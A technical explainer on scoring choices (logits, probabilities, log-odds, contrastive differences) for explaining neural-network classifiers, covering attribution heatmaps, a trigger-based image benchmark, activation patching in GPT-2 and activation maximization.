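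The two findings are compatible because positive and negative attributions cancel in the sum but not in the heatmap. As *IG2* (2024) points out, the gradient and the path have dissimilar directions where the output is flat. Individual pixels can still have large gradients there, even though moving along the path barely changes the output. In Inception-v3, attributions from the whole path had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with those from the flat part and 0.63 with those from the part where the output rises, so the flat part largely determined the heatmap.

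To find out which part of the path gave more accurate attributions, Miglani and colleagues deleted pixels in order of attribution, starting once with the highest and once with the lowest. The area between the two output curves is large when the ranking separates important pixels from unimportant ones. It was 0.284 for the climb alone, 0.249 for the whole path and 0.157 for the flat part. They suggest comparing the usual attributions with those from the climb alone. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also argues for focusing on the region where the logit rises, and shows an example in which the gradient at 2% of the path was enough for an excellent explanation. Guided Integrated Gradients and *IG2* replace the straight line with paths that spend less time in flat regions.

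Using probabilities changes the weight of the flat stretch of the path, where the output levels off. If the probability levels off near 1, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero there and suppresses the noise. If it levels off at 0.5, the factor is at its maximum of 0.25, so the flat stretch gets more weight than any part of the climb before it. Using probabilities therefore helps a path method when predictions are confident and may harm it when they are uncertain.

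### The log-probability

Since the loss is −log p, Lerma and Lucas also tried explaining log p. Its gradient is

∂log p/∂x = (1/p) · ∂p/∂x,

the gradient of the probability divided by one number that is the same for every pixel. After rescaling, a heatmap from a single gradient must therefore look the same for both scores. In a path method, p changes along the way, so the division gives some parts of the path more weight than others. This matches what Lerma and Lucas saw. The differences were barely visible for Grad-CAM and a close variant, but noticeable in their example of RSI Grad-CAM, which uses gradients along a path.

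The effect can be large, as the two-class example shows. The table gives the share of total credit that each stage of the path contributes as the husky logit rises from −6 to 9.21.

| Husky probability during the stage | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 to 0.1 | 25% | 10% | 62% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 29% | 80% | 37% |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 16% | 9% | 1.6% |
| 0.99 to 0.9999 | 30% | 1% | 0.2% |

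A feature the network detects only late on the path, such as a faint marking that becomes visible near full brightness, can receive nearly a third of the credit for the logit but almost none for the probability or log-probability. Credit for the log-probability goes mostly to the features that first raise the husky probability from near zero, and its total is sensitive to the baseline. If the husky probability at the baseline were one in a million instead of 0.0025, the total credit for the log-probability would more than double, from 6.0 to 13.8, while the total for the probability would hardly change.

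The logarithm also does not prevent small gradients in confident predictions. The slope of log p with respect to the class's own logit is 1 − p, which is 0.335 at p = 0.665, 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. For this reason, *GAUGE* (2026) explains the predicted class's logit in its classifier, which takes combinations of data such as images and text, some of which may be missing. The logarithm is better suited than the probability to explaining why the network rejected a class, because its slope is larger when p is small. At p = 0.01, the slope is 0.99 for the logarithm and 0.0099 for the probability.

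Cai proposes adding the logit and the log-probability. The sum keeps a usable gradient when the network is confident, and its explanations highlighted the tiger cat without the dog, as well as the axolotl. But like the raw logit, this score changes when the same amount is added to every logit. In a very confident prediction, the log-probability contributes almost nothing to the sum, so an unwanted connection like the one in the altered VGG19 would show up in the explanation again.

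### A benchmark with planted triggers

To compare these choices by experiment, one needs images for which the correct explanation is known. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) added a trigger pattern to some of a classifier's training images, often a tenth of them, and labelled those images with a chosen target class. The trained network then assigns any image with the trigger to the target class, so a good explanation of that class should mark the trigger.

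The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 10 classes, a set of German traffic sign images, with 43 classes, and ImageNet, with 1,000. With half-transparent triggers, the networks classified between 99.8% and 100% of the marked images as the target class. Compared with an untampered network, accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 94.3% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.4% to 71.7% on ImageNet.

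Yang and colleagues then used nine attribution methods to explain the target class. For each method, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the clean picture and checked how often the network still chose the target class. They also measured how much of the trigger the highest-ranked pixels covered. Replacing pixels this way avoids a weakness of blacking them out, because the repaired picture lies between a clean picture and one with the trigger, and the network has already seen both kinds.

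Grad-CAM and a related method did better when explaining probabilities, while Integrated Gradients and other path methods did better when explaining logits. Lerma and Lucas advise the reverse for both Grad-CAM and path methods. Methods that use plain pixel gradients gave mixed results in the first test but covered more of the trigger when explaining logits.

A likely reason for the Grad-CAM result is that a marked picture still contains its original object, which belongs to a rival class. As with the cat and the dog, a score that depends on rival classes helps separate the mark from the object. For path methods, the problem may be numerical. Yang and colleagues used 50 points per path, and if the probability jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 between two of them, the calculation can miss most of the increase. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The recommendation for path methods is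 also less clear than it looks, because the later experiments explain logits according to the main text but probabilities according to the appendix.

The gap between logits and probabilities shrank as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues argue that this is because softmax's denominator grows with every class, making the probabilities more alike. That explanation is hard to reconcile with networks that pick the target class almost every time. When many rival classes share the remaining probability, their influences on a pixel may average out, so that the probability's gradient resembles the logit's. The three collections also differ in image size and content, and three is a small number for establishing a trend.

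### Choosing a score for deletion tests

Most comparisons of attribution methods use deletion tests, which remove the highest-ranked pixels and measure how far the score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues ran one in 2016 with 150 images, blacking out a tenth of each in 50 steps. The probability of the top class fell further with Integrated Gradients than with plain gradients. They warned that the altered images look unnatural, so the score might fall just because they differ from the images the network was trained on.

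Whoever designs such a test must also choose between the logit and the probability, and this choice can determine the winner. Suppose a photograph shows both the ears and the collar, giving logits of 3, 1 and 0 and a husky probability of 0.844.

| What the test removes | Fall in husky logit | Fall in husky probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ears (husky and wolf down by 1) | 1 | 0.057 |
| Collar (wolf up by 1) | 0 | 0.138 |

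A test favors methods that explain the quantity it measures. A method that ranks the ears first scores higher than one that ranks the collar first if the test measures the logit, but lower if it measures the probability.

The weaknesses of both scores also affect the test. The logit may fall only because the common level changed. The probability hardly changes while it is close to 1. In the two-class example, the husky logit can fall from 9.21 to 4.60, halving its lead over the wolf logit, before the probability drops by 0.01. The probability therefore reveals little about which pixels matter during the first deletions.

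In practice, logits and probabilities can still give similar rankings of explanation methods. Yang and colleagues measured how far each repaired image had returned to its clean state, in both logits and probabilities. Within each dataset, the methods performed consistently across the two.

Cai's tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images did not favor probability heatmaps either, even though the tests all measure probabilities. With Grad-CAM on a ResNet-18, keeping only the highlighted regions reduced the probability by an average of 30.2% for logit heatmaps and 32.6% for probability heatmaps (a smaller loss is better). Removing those regions reduced it by 42.2% and 38.9%, respectively (a larger loss is better). The sum of logit and log-probability did best on both tests, with 18.7% and 51.9%, but its heatmaps also highlighted about a third more of the image. A larger heatmap helps on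 both tests because it keeps more of the image in the first and removes more in the second.

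## Explaining one class against the others

The husky probability depends on the wolf and cat logits, but someone explaining it can't choose how much each of them counts. A contrastive explanation compares a class with one or more named alternatives. People who ask why a classifier chose husky usually want to know why it didn't choose something else, according to work in philosophy and psychology cited in *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022).

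The simplest contrastive score is the logit difference, such as z_husky − z_wolf. It equals log(p_husky/p_wolf), so adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged. Its gradient with respect to the husky logit is always 1, so it does not shrink as the network becomes more confident.

### Combining several rivals

With more than two classes, explaining one against the others requires deciding how much weight to give each of the others. Let φ_c denote the attribution of a feature to the logit of class c, for example the gradient ∂z_c/∂x. Wang and Wang compare three rules for setting the weights.

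- The mean contrast subtracts the plain average over all rivals: φ_c − (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_{s≠c} φ_s.
- The maximum contrast subtracts only the attribution to the rival with the highest logit.
- The weighted contrast, which is their own proposal, subtracts a weighted average: φ_c − Σ_{s≠c} α_s φ_s.

The weights α_s come from a softmax over the rivals alone:

α_s = exp(z_s) / Σ_{k≠c} exp(z_k) = p_s/(1 − p_c).

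For the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, the wolf gets a weight of 0.731 and the cat 0.269.

With two classes, all three rules reduce to the logit difference. With n > 2 classes, the mean contrast is n/(n − 1) times the attribution to the centred logit, so the two heatmaps differ only in scale. Wang and Wang object that the mean contrast weights all the other classes equally. In a classifier of 200 bird species, each of the others has a weight of only 1/199, and the heatmaps they obtained were almost the same as those of the plain logit. The maximum contrast compares a class only with the strongest of the others, so its heatmaps for the two most probable classes are exact negatives of each other, and neither contains anything about the third.

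### The log-odds

Wang and Wang prove that, for gradient methods, the weighted contrast is equivalent to explaining the probability. The proof takes two lines. Starting from the derivative of softmax,

∂p_c/∂x = p_c(1 − p_c) · ∂z_c/∂x − p_c · Σ_{s≠c} p_s · ∂z_s/∂x.

Since p_s = (1 − p_c)α_s, the factor 1 − p_c comes out of the sum as well:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c(1 − p_c) · [∂z_c/∂x − Σ_{s≠c} α_s · ∂z_s/∂x].

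The bracket is the weighted contrast. The factor in front of it is the one that vanishes when the network is confident, and there is a score whose gradient lacks it. The log-odds of a class are the logarithm of its probability divided by the combined probability of all other classes:

log(p_c/(1 − p_c)) = z_c − log Σ_{s≠c} exp(z_s).

Differentiating the right-hand side gives ∂z_c/∂x − Σ α_s · ∂z_s/∂x, which is the weighted contrast. The log-odds are therefore unaffected by both the arbitrary common level of the logits and the saturation that softmax adds. In a two-class network with a single sigmoid output, the one logit is already the log-odds.

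The husky log-odds for the photograph are 2 − log(2.718 + 1) = 0.69. The features from the earlier examples change the scores as follows.

| Feature | Husky minus wolf | Husky minus cat | Mean contrast | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| Collar: wolf down by 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.31 |
| Ears: husky and wolf up by 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.87 |
| Fur: husky up by 1, wolf up by 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.05 |
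| Legs: all three up by 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.69 |

The thick fur brings the wolf's score level with the husky's and lowers the husky's log-odds by 0.74. Yet the mean contrast does not count the fur against the husky, because it gives the cat and the wolf equal weight.

Cai derived the same relation for Grad-CAM. If E_c is the heatmap of a class's logit, the heatmap of its probability is

p_c · Σ_{k≠c} p_k(E_c − E_k).

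The probabilities p_k of the rivals sum to 1 − p_c, so this equals p_c(1 − p_c) · [E_c − Σ α_k E_k], which is the formula above with heatmaps in place of gradients. This equality holds only before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, because that step is not linear. (One intermediate line of Cai's proof has its signs reversed, but the result is right.)

The gradients of the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds are the weighted contrast multiplied by p(1 − p), 1 − p and 1 respectively, so for a single gradient all three give the same heatmap after rescaling. The choice matters when someone averages attributions over many images or when the network is almost certain. When the network is almost certain, software should compute the log-odds from the logits, because a probability rounded to 1 gives an infinite result.

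The choice also matters for path methods. Wang and Wang extend their equivalence to Integrated Gradients for ReLU networks without bias terms and a black baseline image. In such a network, every logit changes in proportion to the image's brightness, so the integrated gradient of a logit is its final gradient times the input. But the weights α change along the path. For the husky photograph, they start at one half each, because a black image gives three equal logits, and end at 0.731 and 0.269. Combining the integrated gradients of the three logits with the final weights gives attributions that total 1.27, whereas the log-odds rise by 1.38. Integrating the log-odds themselves gives attributions that add up to the full rise, though flat stretches in the logits remain a problem either way.

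### Relevance maps that looked the same for every class

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) is an older method that distributes a class's logit backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share, called relevance, to the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed, until the whole logit has been divided among the pixels.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied LRP to three ImageNet classifiers. For each picture, they explained the three most probable classes and ten classes chosen at random from the top hundred. The maps for different classes were almost identical. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the map for "zebra" showed both animals. Gu and colleagues attributed this to the units that are inactive for the picture and to the pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value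 in each region. Both determine which pixels can receive relevance, and neither depends on the class being explained.

Gu and colleagues' remedy, Contrastive LRP (CLRP), subtracts a second map that stands for "non-zebra". One version makes this map by dividing the class's score equally among all the other classes and propagating it backwards from there. For the husky, with a logit of 2, this amounts to starting with 2 at husky and −1 each at wolf and cat, which is the mean contrast. In pictures with several animals, the CLRP maps separated the animals. Gu and colleagues also covered the patch of 9 × 9 pixels around each map's highest point and measured how far the class's activation fell. On VGG16 the average fall was 0.371 for LRP and 0.384 for this version of CLRP, but 0.448 for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the class. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well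 a method tells classes apart. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that similar classes still get similar maps.

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, traced a fault in CLRP to its equal penalties. In their example of a small network, the penalties from two rival classes cancel the relevance of the unit that supports the target class, so the wrong input gets the credit. CLRP also seemed to struggle with pictures of birds for which the network had many similar classes; ImageNet has about 60 classes of birds. Their version starts from the derivative of softmax. For the husky photograph, the starting values are 0.223, −0.163 and −0.060. Dividing them by 0.223 gives 1, −0.731 and −0.269, so the method is the weighted contrast multiplied by a constant, published three years before Wang and Wang.

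Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, this time measuring the probability. They also ran it for the second most probable class, which is often a different object from the main one. For that class, their method did best at every patch size. Covering the patch that plain LRP ranked highest raised the second class's probability, presumably because the patch lay on the main object. Their method did poorly when the target filled the whole picture or was a minor part of it, such as the chocolate sauce on a dessert. Iwana and colleagues think the rival classes overwhelm the target in such pictures.

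### Tests on ImageNet and on birds

Wang and Wang first tested the contrasts on nine ImageNet networks, using the 50,000 validation images. They changed every pixel slightly, up or down according to the sign of its attribution, in 1, 2 or 10 steps. The weighted contrast raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy more than the other rules did. Changes in the logit did not track changes in accuracy.

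Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, wrote their own code and found the same pattern. In their runs, the weighted and maximum contrasts raised the probability and accuracy, while the plain logit gradient and the mean contrast raised the logit. They also point out that a method based on the probability is bound to do well when it is judged by the probability. This objection is decisive for this experiment because the sign of a score's gradient gives the pixel changes that raise that score fastest when each pixel may change only slightly. The result therefore mostly confirms the derivation above.

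The second experiment made larger changes to the pictures. It used a VGG-16 network trained to distinguish the 200 bird species in the CUB-200 collection, and included only pictures in which the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. Wang and Wang computed a Grad-CAM heatmap for each of the two most probable species, then blurred the picture except where the heatmap was positive, or except where it was negative. They measured each species' share of the two species' combined probability. If an explanation is good, a species' share should rise when only its positive regions remain and fall when only its negative regions remain.

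In one of their images, the network gave northern fulmar a probability of 0.731 and black-footed albatross 0.221. Blurring the regions that the logit heatmap marked as negative for albatross should have raised the albatross probability, but lowered it to 0.013. Blurring the regions that the weighted contrast marked as negative raised it to 0.835.

Eriksson and colleagues ran the test again, blurring equally many pixels for both kinds of heatmap so that neither could gain from the size of its regions. They obtained these average shares with a Gaussian blur:

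| Regions kept | Share before | Logit heatmap | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the top species | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Negative for the top species | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Positive for the second species | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative for the second species | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Wang and Wang had reported 0.406 and 0.776 for the positive regions of the second species, so the main result held up. Filling the masked regions with black or the average colour instead of blurring them made little difference.

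The logit heatmap fails most clearly in the last row, where regions that supposedly count against the second species raise its share from 0.288 to 0.402. Blurring much of a picture may move the shares towards one half regardless of which regions remain. If so, the rise to 0.461 in the row above is also weak evidence. A rise to 0.759 is much harder to explain this way because it reverses the network's preference. The objection to the measure still applies, but is weaker, because the algebra covers only tiny changes and blurring half a bird is a large one.

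Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce everything. Their heatmaps looked different from the published ones, perhaps because Wang and Wang had not described how they drew theirs. Wang and Wang had stated that the positive areas in ordinary logit heatmaps are much larger than the negative ones, but Eriksson and colleagues found the reverse in every picture they showed. They also found that the original description gave the wrong limit on pixel changes, 0.001 instead of 0.003, and a wrong formula for enforcing it. When they extended the method to a vision transformer, most of the Grad-CAM maps made no sense with or without contrast. Another technique, which follows attention back through the layers, worked better.

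The advantage also depends on the second species having a substantial probability. In pictures where that probability was below 0.1, the top species had an average probability of 0.985. Keeping only its positive regions changed that average to 0.981 with the logit and 0.979 with the weighted contrast. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that when many species have low probabilities, they cancel each other out in the weighted average, leaving roughly the plain logit heatmap. This is probably why probability heatmaps did no better in Cai's tests, which covered the whole ImageNet validation set and always explained the predicted class.

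### Why one word and not another

A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and the choice settles several things at once, such as part of speech, number and meaning. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that ordinary attributions don't separate the evidence for each. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary explanation tends to give most credit to "from", which requires any verb after it to end in "-ing" but fits "crying" and "walking" equally well. When Yin and Neubig explained the difference between the outputs for "barking" and "crying", "dog" stood out, and when they compared "barking" with "walking", "stop" did.

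They adapted three attribution methods in this way. Two use the gradient of the difference, and the third deletes one input word at a time and records how the difference changes. They tested these methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". A set of rules picked out the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, here "teenagers". In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive versions generally ranked these words higher than the ordinary versions did, and the ordinary versions did not always beat random scores. The advantage was mostly larger when the determining word was further from the word that differs. However, the rules identify the evidence a grammarian would use, and the model may have used something else.

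Ten graduate students then guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, with or without an explanation, and gave 4,000 answers in all.

| Explanation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% |
| Deletion | 63.1% |
| Deletion, contrastive | 64.6% |

The gains from contrast are statistically significant but small, about one and a half percentage points. The task also suited contrastive explanations, because the students had to choose between the same two words that the explanation compared.

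### Logit difference in activation patching

Researchers who study the inside of language models use the logit difference less as something to explain than as a measuring instrument. In activation patching, they run a model on a clean prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its internal activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", but replace the activation of one component with the stored one. If this moves the answer from Rome back towards Paris, the component matters for the answer. With LD for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the usual measure of the effect is

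(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted),

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the clean result completely.

Measuring the probability of "Paris" instead makes equal changes to its logit look unequal. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The log-odds rise by 2 in both cases if the other logits don't change.

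Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the probability can miss components altogether. They studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small usually completes with "Mary". On average its logit for the right name exceeds that for the wrong one by about 3.5, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports, so the right name is about 33 times as probable. Earlier work had found two attention heads that push against the right name. (An attention head is a component that copies information from one position in the text to another.)

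Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentence by swapping the second "John" for "Mary" and counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average head's. The corrupted prompt left "Mary" with a probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower the probability by 0.03 at most, and detection required a drop of 0.027. Restoring one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, so that head went undetected, while the logit difference was enough to detect both. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and they could detect neither head from it. They could still detect both from the logit difference, because it has no lower limit. The log-odds have no lower limit either, but Zhang and Nanda did not test them.

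The measure can also change where a researcher locates a piece of knowledge. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored groups of layers at different tokens in prompts about facts. The last token of the subject mattered 4.33 times as much as its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. Nobody knows the correct ratio, so the comparison doesn't show which measure is right.

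A logit difference rises just as much when a patch lowers the wrong answer's logit as when it raises the right answer's. *How to use and interpret activation patching* treats this as a particular concern because the corrupted model probably already gives the wrong answer a high probability. Reporting the two logits separately would help, but each would again depend on the level common to all the logits.

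### The choice of rival

A contrastive explanation depends on which rival class is chosen. In the table of husky scores, the ears contribute nothing against wolf and a full point against cat, and the collar does the reverse. Both results are correct because they are different comparisons, but someone who wants to show that a classifier relies on sensible evidence can pick the rival that makes it look better. An explanation should therefore always name the rival class.

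With the log-odds, the network's own outputs determine how much weight each rival gets. The log-odds also have the advantage of not depending on how finely the list of classes divides the rivals. Suppose the designers split "wolf" into two subspecies, each with half of the wolf probability. The log-odds of husky stay at 0.69, while the mean contrast rises from 1.5 to 1.8 even though the picture is the same.

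Leaving the choice of comparison classes to the network can still produce an unhelpful comparison. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph of a cello next to a guitar. A ResNet-50 gave cello a probability of 0.839, acoustic guitar 0.081, banjo 0.036 and violin 0.021. In the weighted contrast for cello, acoustic guitar gets a weight of 0.50 and violin 0.13. The explanation therefore mostly compares the cello with the guitar beside it, although a person would want to know why the network classified it as a cello rather than a violin.

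Xie and colleagues therefore explain all the leading classes together. They first group the classes that tend to appear together among a network's top predictions on its training images. Cello and violin form one group, and the guitars and the banjo another. The method then contrasts the groups with each other, and afterwards the classes within each group. A group's logit is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its members' logits, which is also how the log-odds combine all the other classes into one.

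In a study of 120 students, half of whom had experience with image networks, participants matched two heatmaps to two easily confused labels. Among the experienced students, those who saw separate heatmaps for each class were right 45% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Those who saw a one-stage contrast were right 57% of the time, and those who saw a two-stage contrast were right 83% of the time. The figures for students without such experience were 40%, 51% and 75%. Part of the gap between the two contrast methods may arise because the one-stage method multiplied one map by the inverse of another instead of subtracting. Correct matching also shows only that the two maps differ in a way people understand. The two-stage method also did better in a separate test with deleted pixels, but that test scored each class only against others in its own group, which is the comparison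 the method was built to make.

One can also explain every entry of the probability vector and leave the comparison to the reader. Shapley values, which Cai uses to derive heatmaps, suit this well. They credit each feature with its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the features. If the collar and the ears are the only features, added to the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, their Shapley values for the three probabilities are:

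| Feature | Husky | Wolf | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collar | +0.130 | −0.142 | +0.012 |
| Ears | +0.048 | +0.011 | −0.060 |

Each row sums to zero, apart from rounding. The probability that the collar adds to husky comes from wolf, and the probability that the ears add comes from cat, which a single husky score doesn't show. But such a table becomes unreadable with a thousand classes, and its values saturate like those of any other explanation of probabilities. Shapley values of logits avoid this saturation, and subtracting one class's values from another's gives the Shapley values of the logit difference.

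### Evidence that the classes share

The other common objection is that contrast discards whatever the classes have in common. Zhang and Nanda count this as a benefit. A head that raises the logits of all names equally helps GPT-2 produce a name, but it doesn't affect the choice between John and Mary, so the logit difference leaves it out. A researcher who wants to know why the model produces a name at all would have to include that head by contrasting "Mary" with words that aren't names.

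Grouping the classes recovers part of what the husky contrast loses. If husky and wolf form a group of canines, the ears raise the canine logit by 1 relative to cat, so they get full credit for making the animal look like a canine. They don't change the husky logit relative to wolf. The collar raises the husky logit by 1 relative to wolf, but lowers the canine logit by 0.19 because it makes wolf less likely.

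The four legs still get no credit at either stage. No grouping of the three classes distinguishes the picture of the lorry from the photograph of the dog either, because the network gives both the same probabilities.

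## Inputs that maximize an output unit

Activation maximization searches for a picture that gives a chosen class as high a score as possible, whereas attribution methods divide the score of a given picture among its parts. The aim is to show what the output unit responds to in general. Because the search makes whatever changes raise the score, the choice of logit or probability as the score can change what the picture contains.

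### How the search works

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the method to a 2009 report by Erhan, Bengio and others. The search begins with some image x, usually random noise. Software computes the gradient of the chosen score a with respect to every pixel and moves the image a small step in that direction:

x ← x + ε · ∂a/∂x.

The search keeps changing the image until the score passes a threshold or a set number of steps is complete. Training works in much the same way, but it changes the weights instead of the image.

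Without further constraints, the search tends to produce fine-grained noise. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows an image that an ImageNet classifier labels "bell pepper", although no person would recognize a pepper in it. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for unnatural images, called a regularizer, from the score. It may penalize extreme pixel values or large differences between neighbouring pixels. Randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step also helps. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses such random changes to search for images that produce internal activations pointing in a chosen direction, because the plain search often produced similar noise.

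A stronger constraint is to search only among the pictures that an image generator can produce. The generator is a second network that turns a code, for example 4,096 numbers, into a realistic picture. The search follows the gradient back through the classifier and then the generator, and changes the code instead of the pixels. The pictures look much better, but it is unclear whether a detail comes from the classifier or the generator.

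### The case for the logit

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes. They started from an image of zeros, maximized

z_c(x) − λ‖x‖²,

and added the average training image to the result. They chose the logit because maximizing the probability "can be achieved by minimising the scores of other classes", whereas they wanted the search to concentrate on the class in question. They also tried the probability, but the results "were not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation.

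Maximizing the logit instead of the probability is still common advice. The software library tf-keras-vis includes a helper, ReplaceToLinear, that swaps the final softmax for a linear output so that the search uses the logit. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, give the same reason as Simonyan and colleagues for using logits in three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, but they do not compare logits with probabilities. Their "ladybug" images all contain red-and-black spotted patterns, though the smallest network's images tend to show clusters of ladybugs and the transformer's are more diffuse.

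The failed attempt to maximize the probability is weak evidence against including the other classes in the score. The logarithm of the probability also includes them, and it rises exactly when the probability rises, so both scores have the same maximum among images of a fixed length. If one works and the other doesn't, the cause must be the search or the balance with the regularizer. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, suspect the search, because the gradient of the probability is p_c times the gradient of its logarithm, so it nearly vanishes when p_c is close to zero.

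With 1,000 classes, a typical starting probability might be 0.001. The gradient of the probability is then a thousandth of the gradient of its logarithm, but the penalty λ‖x‖² does not shrink. A λ that works well for maximizing the logit could therefore keep the image close to zero, too faint to be visually prominent.

### An example with two features

A linear classifier can illustrate which input maximizes each score. Suppose the input x is two numbers, ear pointedness and collar visibility, each with an average of zero. As in the earlier examples, pointed ears raise the husky and wolf logits equally, and a visible collar lowers the wolf logit. The weights are therefore (1, 0) for husky, (1, −1) for wolf and (0, 0) for cat, and the logit for class c is w_c · x. The search must keep the norm of x fixed, here at 2, because otherwise it could raise the husky or wolf logit without limit.

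If the length of x is fixed, w_c · x is largest when x points in the same direction as w_c. The image that maximizes the husky logit is therefore (2, 0), with very pointed ears and an average collar. Its logits are 2, 2 and 0, so softmax gives husky and wolf a probability of 0.468 each.

The gradient of the log-probability is w_c minus the probability-weighted mean of all the class weights. At the maximum, it must be parallel to x, since otherwise turning x slightly would raise the score. So

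x ∝ w_c − Σ_i p_i(x) · w_i.

The probabilities on the right-hand side depend on x, so a solution must satisfy the equation with the probabilities that it produces itself. For husky, the right-hand side is (p_cat, p_wolf). The image (1.41, 1.41) satisfies the condition because it gives wolf and cat the same logit, 0, and therefore the same probability. This image gives husky a probability of 0.673.

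Simonyan and colleagues were right that an image can raise a class's probability by lowering the logits of other classes. The collar appears in the second image only because it lowers the wolf logit. But their remedy, maximizing the logit instead, depends on an arbitrary amount shared by all the logits. Adding the same vector v to every class's weights shifts all the logits equally for any given image, so it changes no probability, but it does change which image maximizes the logit.

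| Added vector v | New husky weights | Image maximizing the logit | Its husky probability | Image maximizing the log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.468 | (1.41, 1.41) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 1.41) | 0.673 | (1.41, 1.41) |
| (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0.107 | (1.41, 1.41) |

With v = (0, 1), the collar raises husky and cat instead of lowering wolf. Softmax doesn't distinguish between the two, but the collar now appears in the logit image, although maximizing the logit was supposed to keep it out. With v = (−2, 0), the "husky" image has the opposite of pointed ears, and the classifier calls it a cat with a probability of 0.787. The log-probability image stays the same because the probabilities add up to one, so v cancels:

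(w_c + v) − Σ_i p_i(w_i + v) = w_c − Σ_i p_i w_i.

In a deep network, the last internal vector takes the place of the input, although its length can vary and there may be no image that produces the ideal vector. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes the same alteration for heatmaps. Adding a constant to all the classes' weights for one internal feature can make that feature dominate the heatmap, and subtracting a constant can make the feature's weight negative, so that a highlighted region disappears.

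The weights of ordinary image classifiers are less arbitrary than this, since weight decay pulls their sum across classes towards zero. The logit is then close to the centred logit, whose maximizing image lies along w_c minus the plain mean of the weights. In the example, that image is again (1.41, 1.41). So in a network with centred weights, the collar appears even when the search maximizes the logit. Simonyan and colleagues' objective excludes features that count against rival classes only if the weights' common level happens to cancel them.

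The image that maximizes a unit's log-probability can change with the maximum norm allowed for the input. When this limit is very small, all the probabilities are nearly equal, so the image approaches the one that maximizes the centred logit. When the limit is very large, the other units with the highest logits have almost all the remaining probability, so the search mainly increases the gap between the target unit's logit and theirs.

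### Images that fit only one class

Real classifiers have cases like the wolf-like husky in the first row of the table. According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, maximizing the logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate the "impala" unit too, possibly more strongly than the hartebeest unit, so the image may not show anything specific to hartebeests. To find what is unique to a unit, Nguyen and colleagues recommend maximizing the probability or its logarithm, whereas Simonyan and colleagues wanted the opposite from the method.

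Another option is to maximize the difference between two class scores. The survey suggests raising the impala score while lowering the hartebeest score to see how a network tells the two animals apart. In the linear example, maximizing z_husky − z_wolf gives the image (0, 2), which contains only the collar. Adding v to all the weights doesn't change this image. But its husky probability is only 0.468, the same as its cat probability, so an image that separates two classes isn't necessarily a good example of either.

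*Plug & Play Generative Networks* also has a theoretical argument for the log-probability. Nguyen and colleagues treat the search as drawing images from a joint model, in which the probability of an image together with its class is p(x) · p(c given x). Each step then adds three terms to the image:

ε₁ · ∇log p(x) + ε₂ · ∇log p_c(x) + random noise.

The first term moves the image towards realistic pictures, the second moves it towards the class, and the noise produces variety. Using the logit in the second term would be wrong, because the logit also contains log S, which on the density reading is the classifier's estimate of how plausible the image is. The scheme would then count plausibility twice, and one of the two estimates, log S, could be shifted by any amount.

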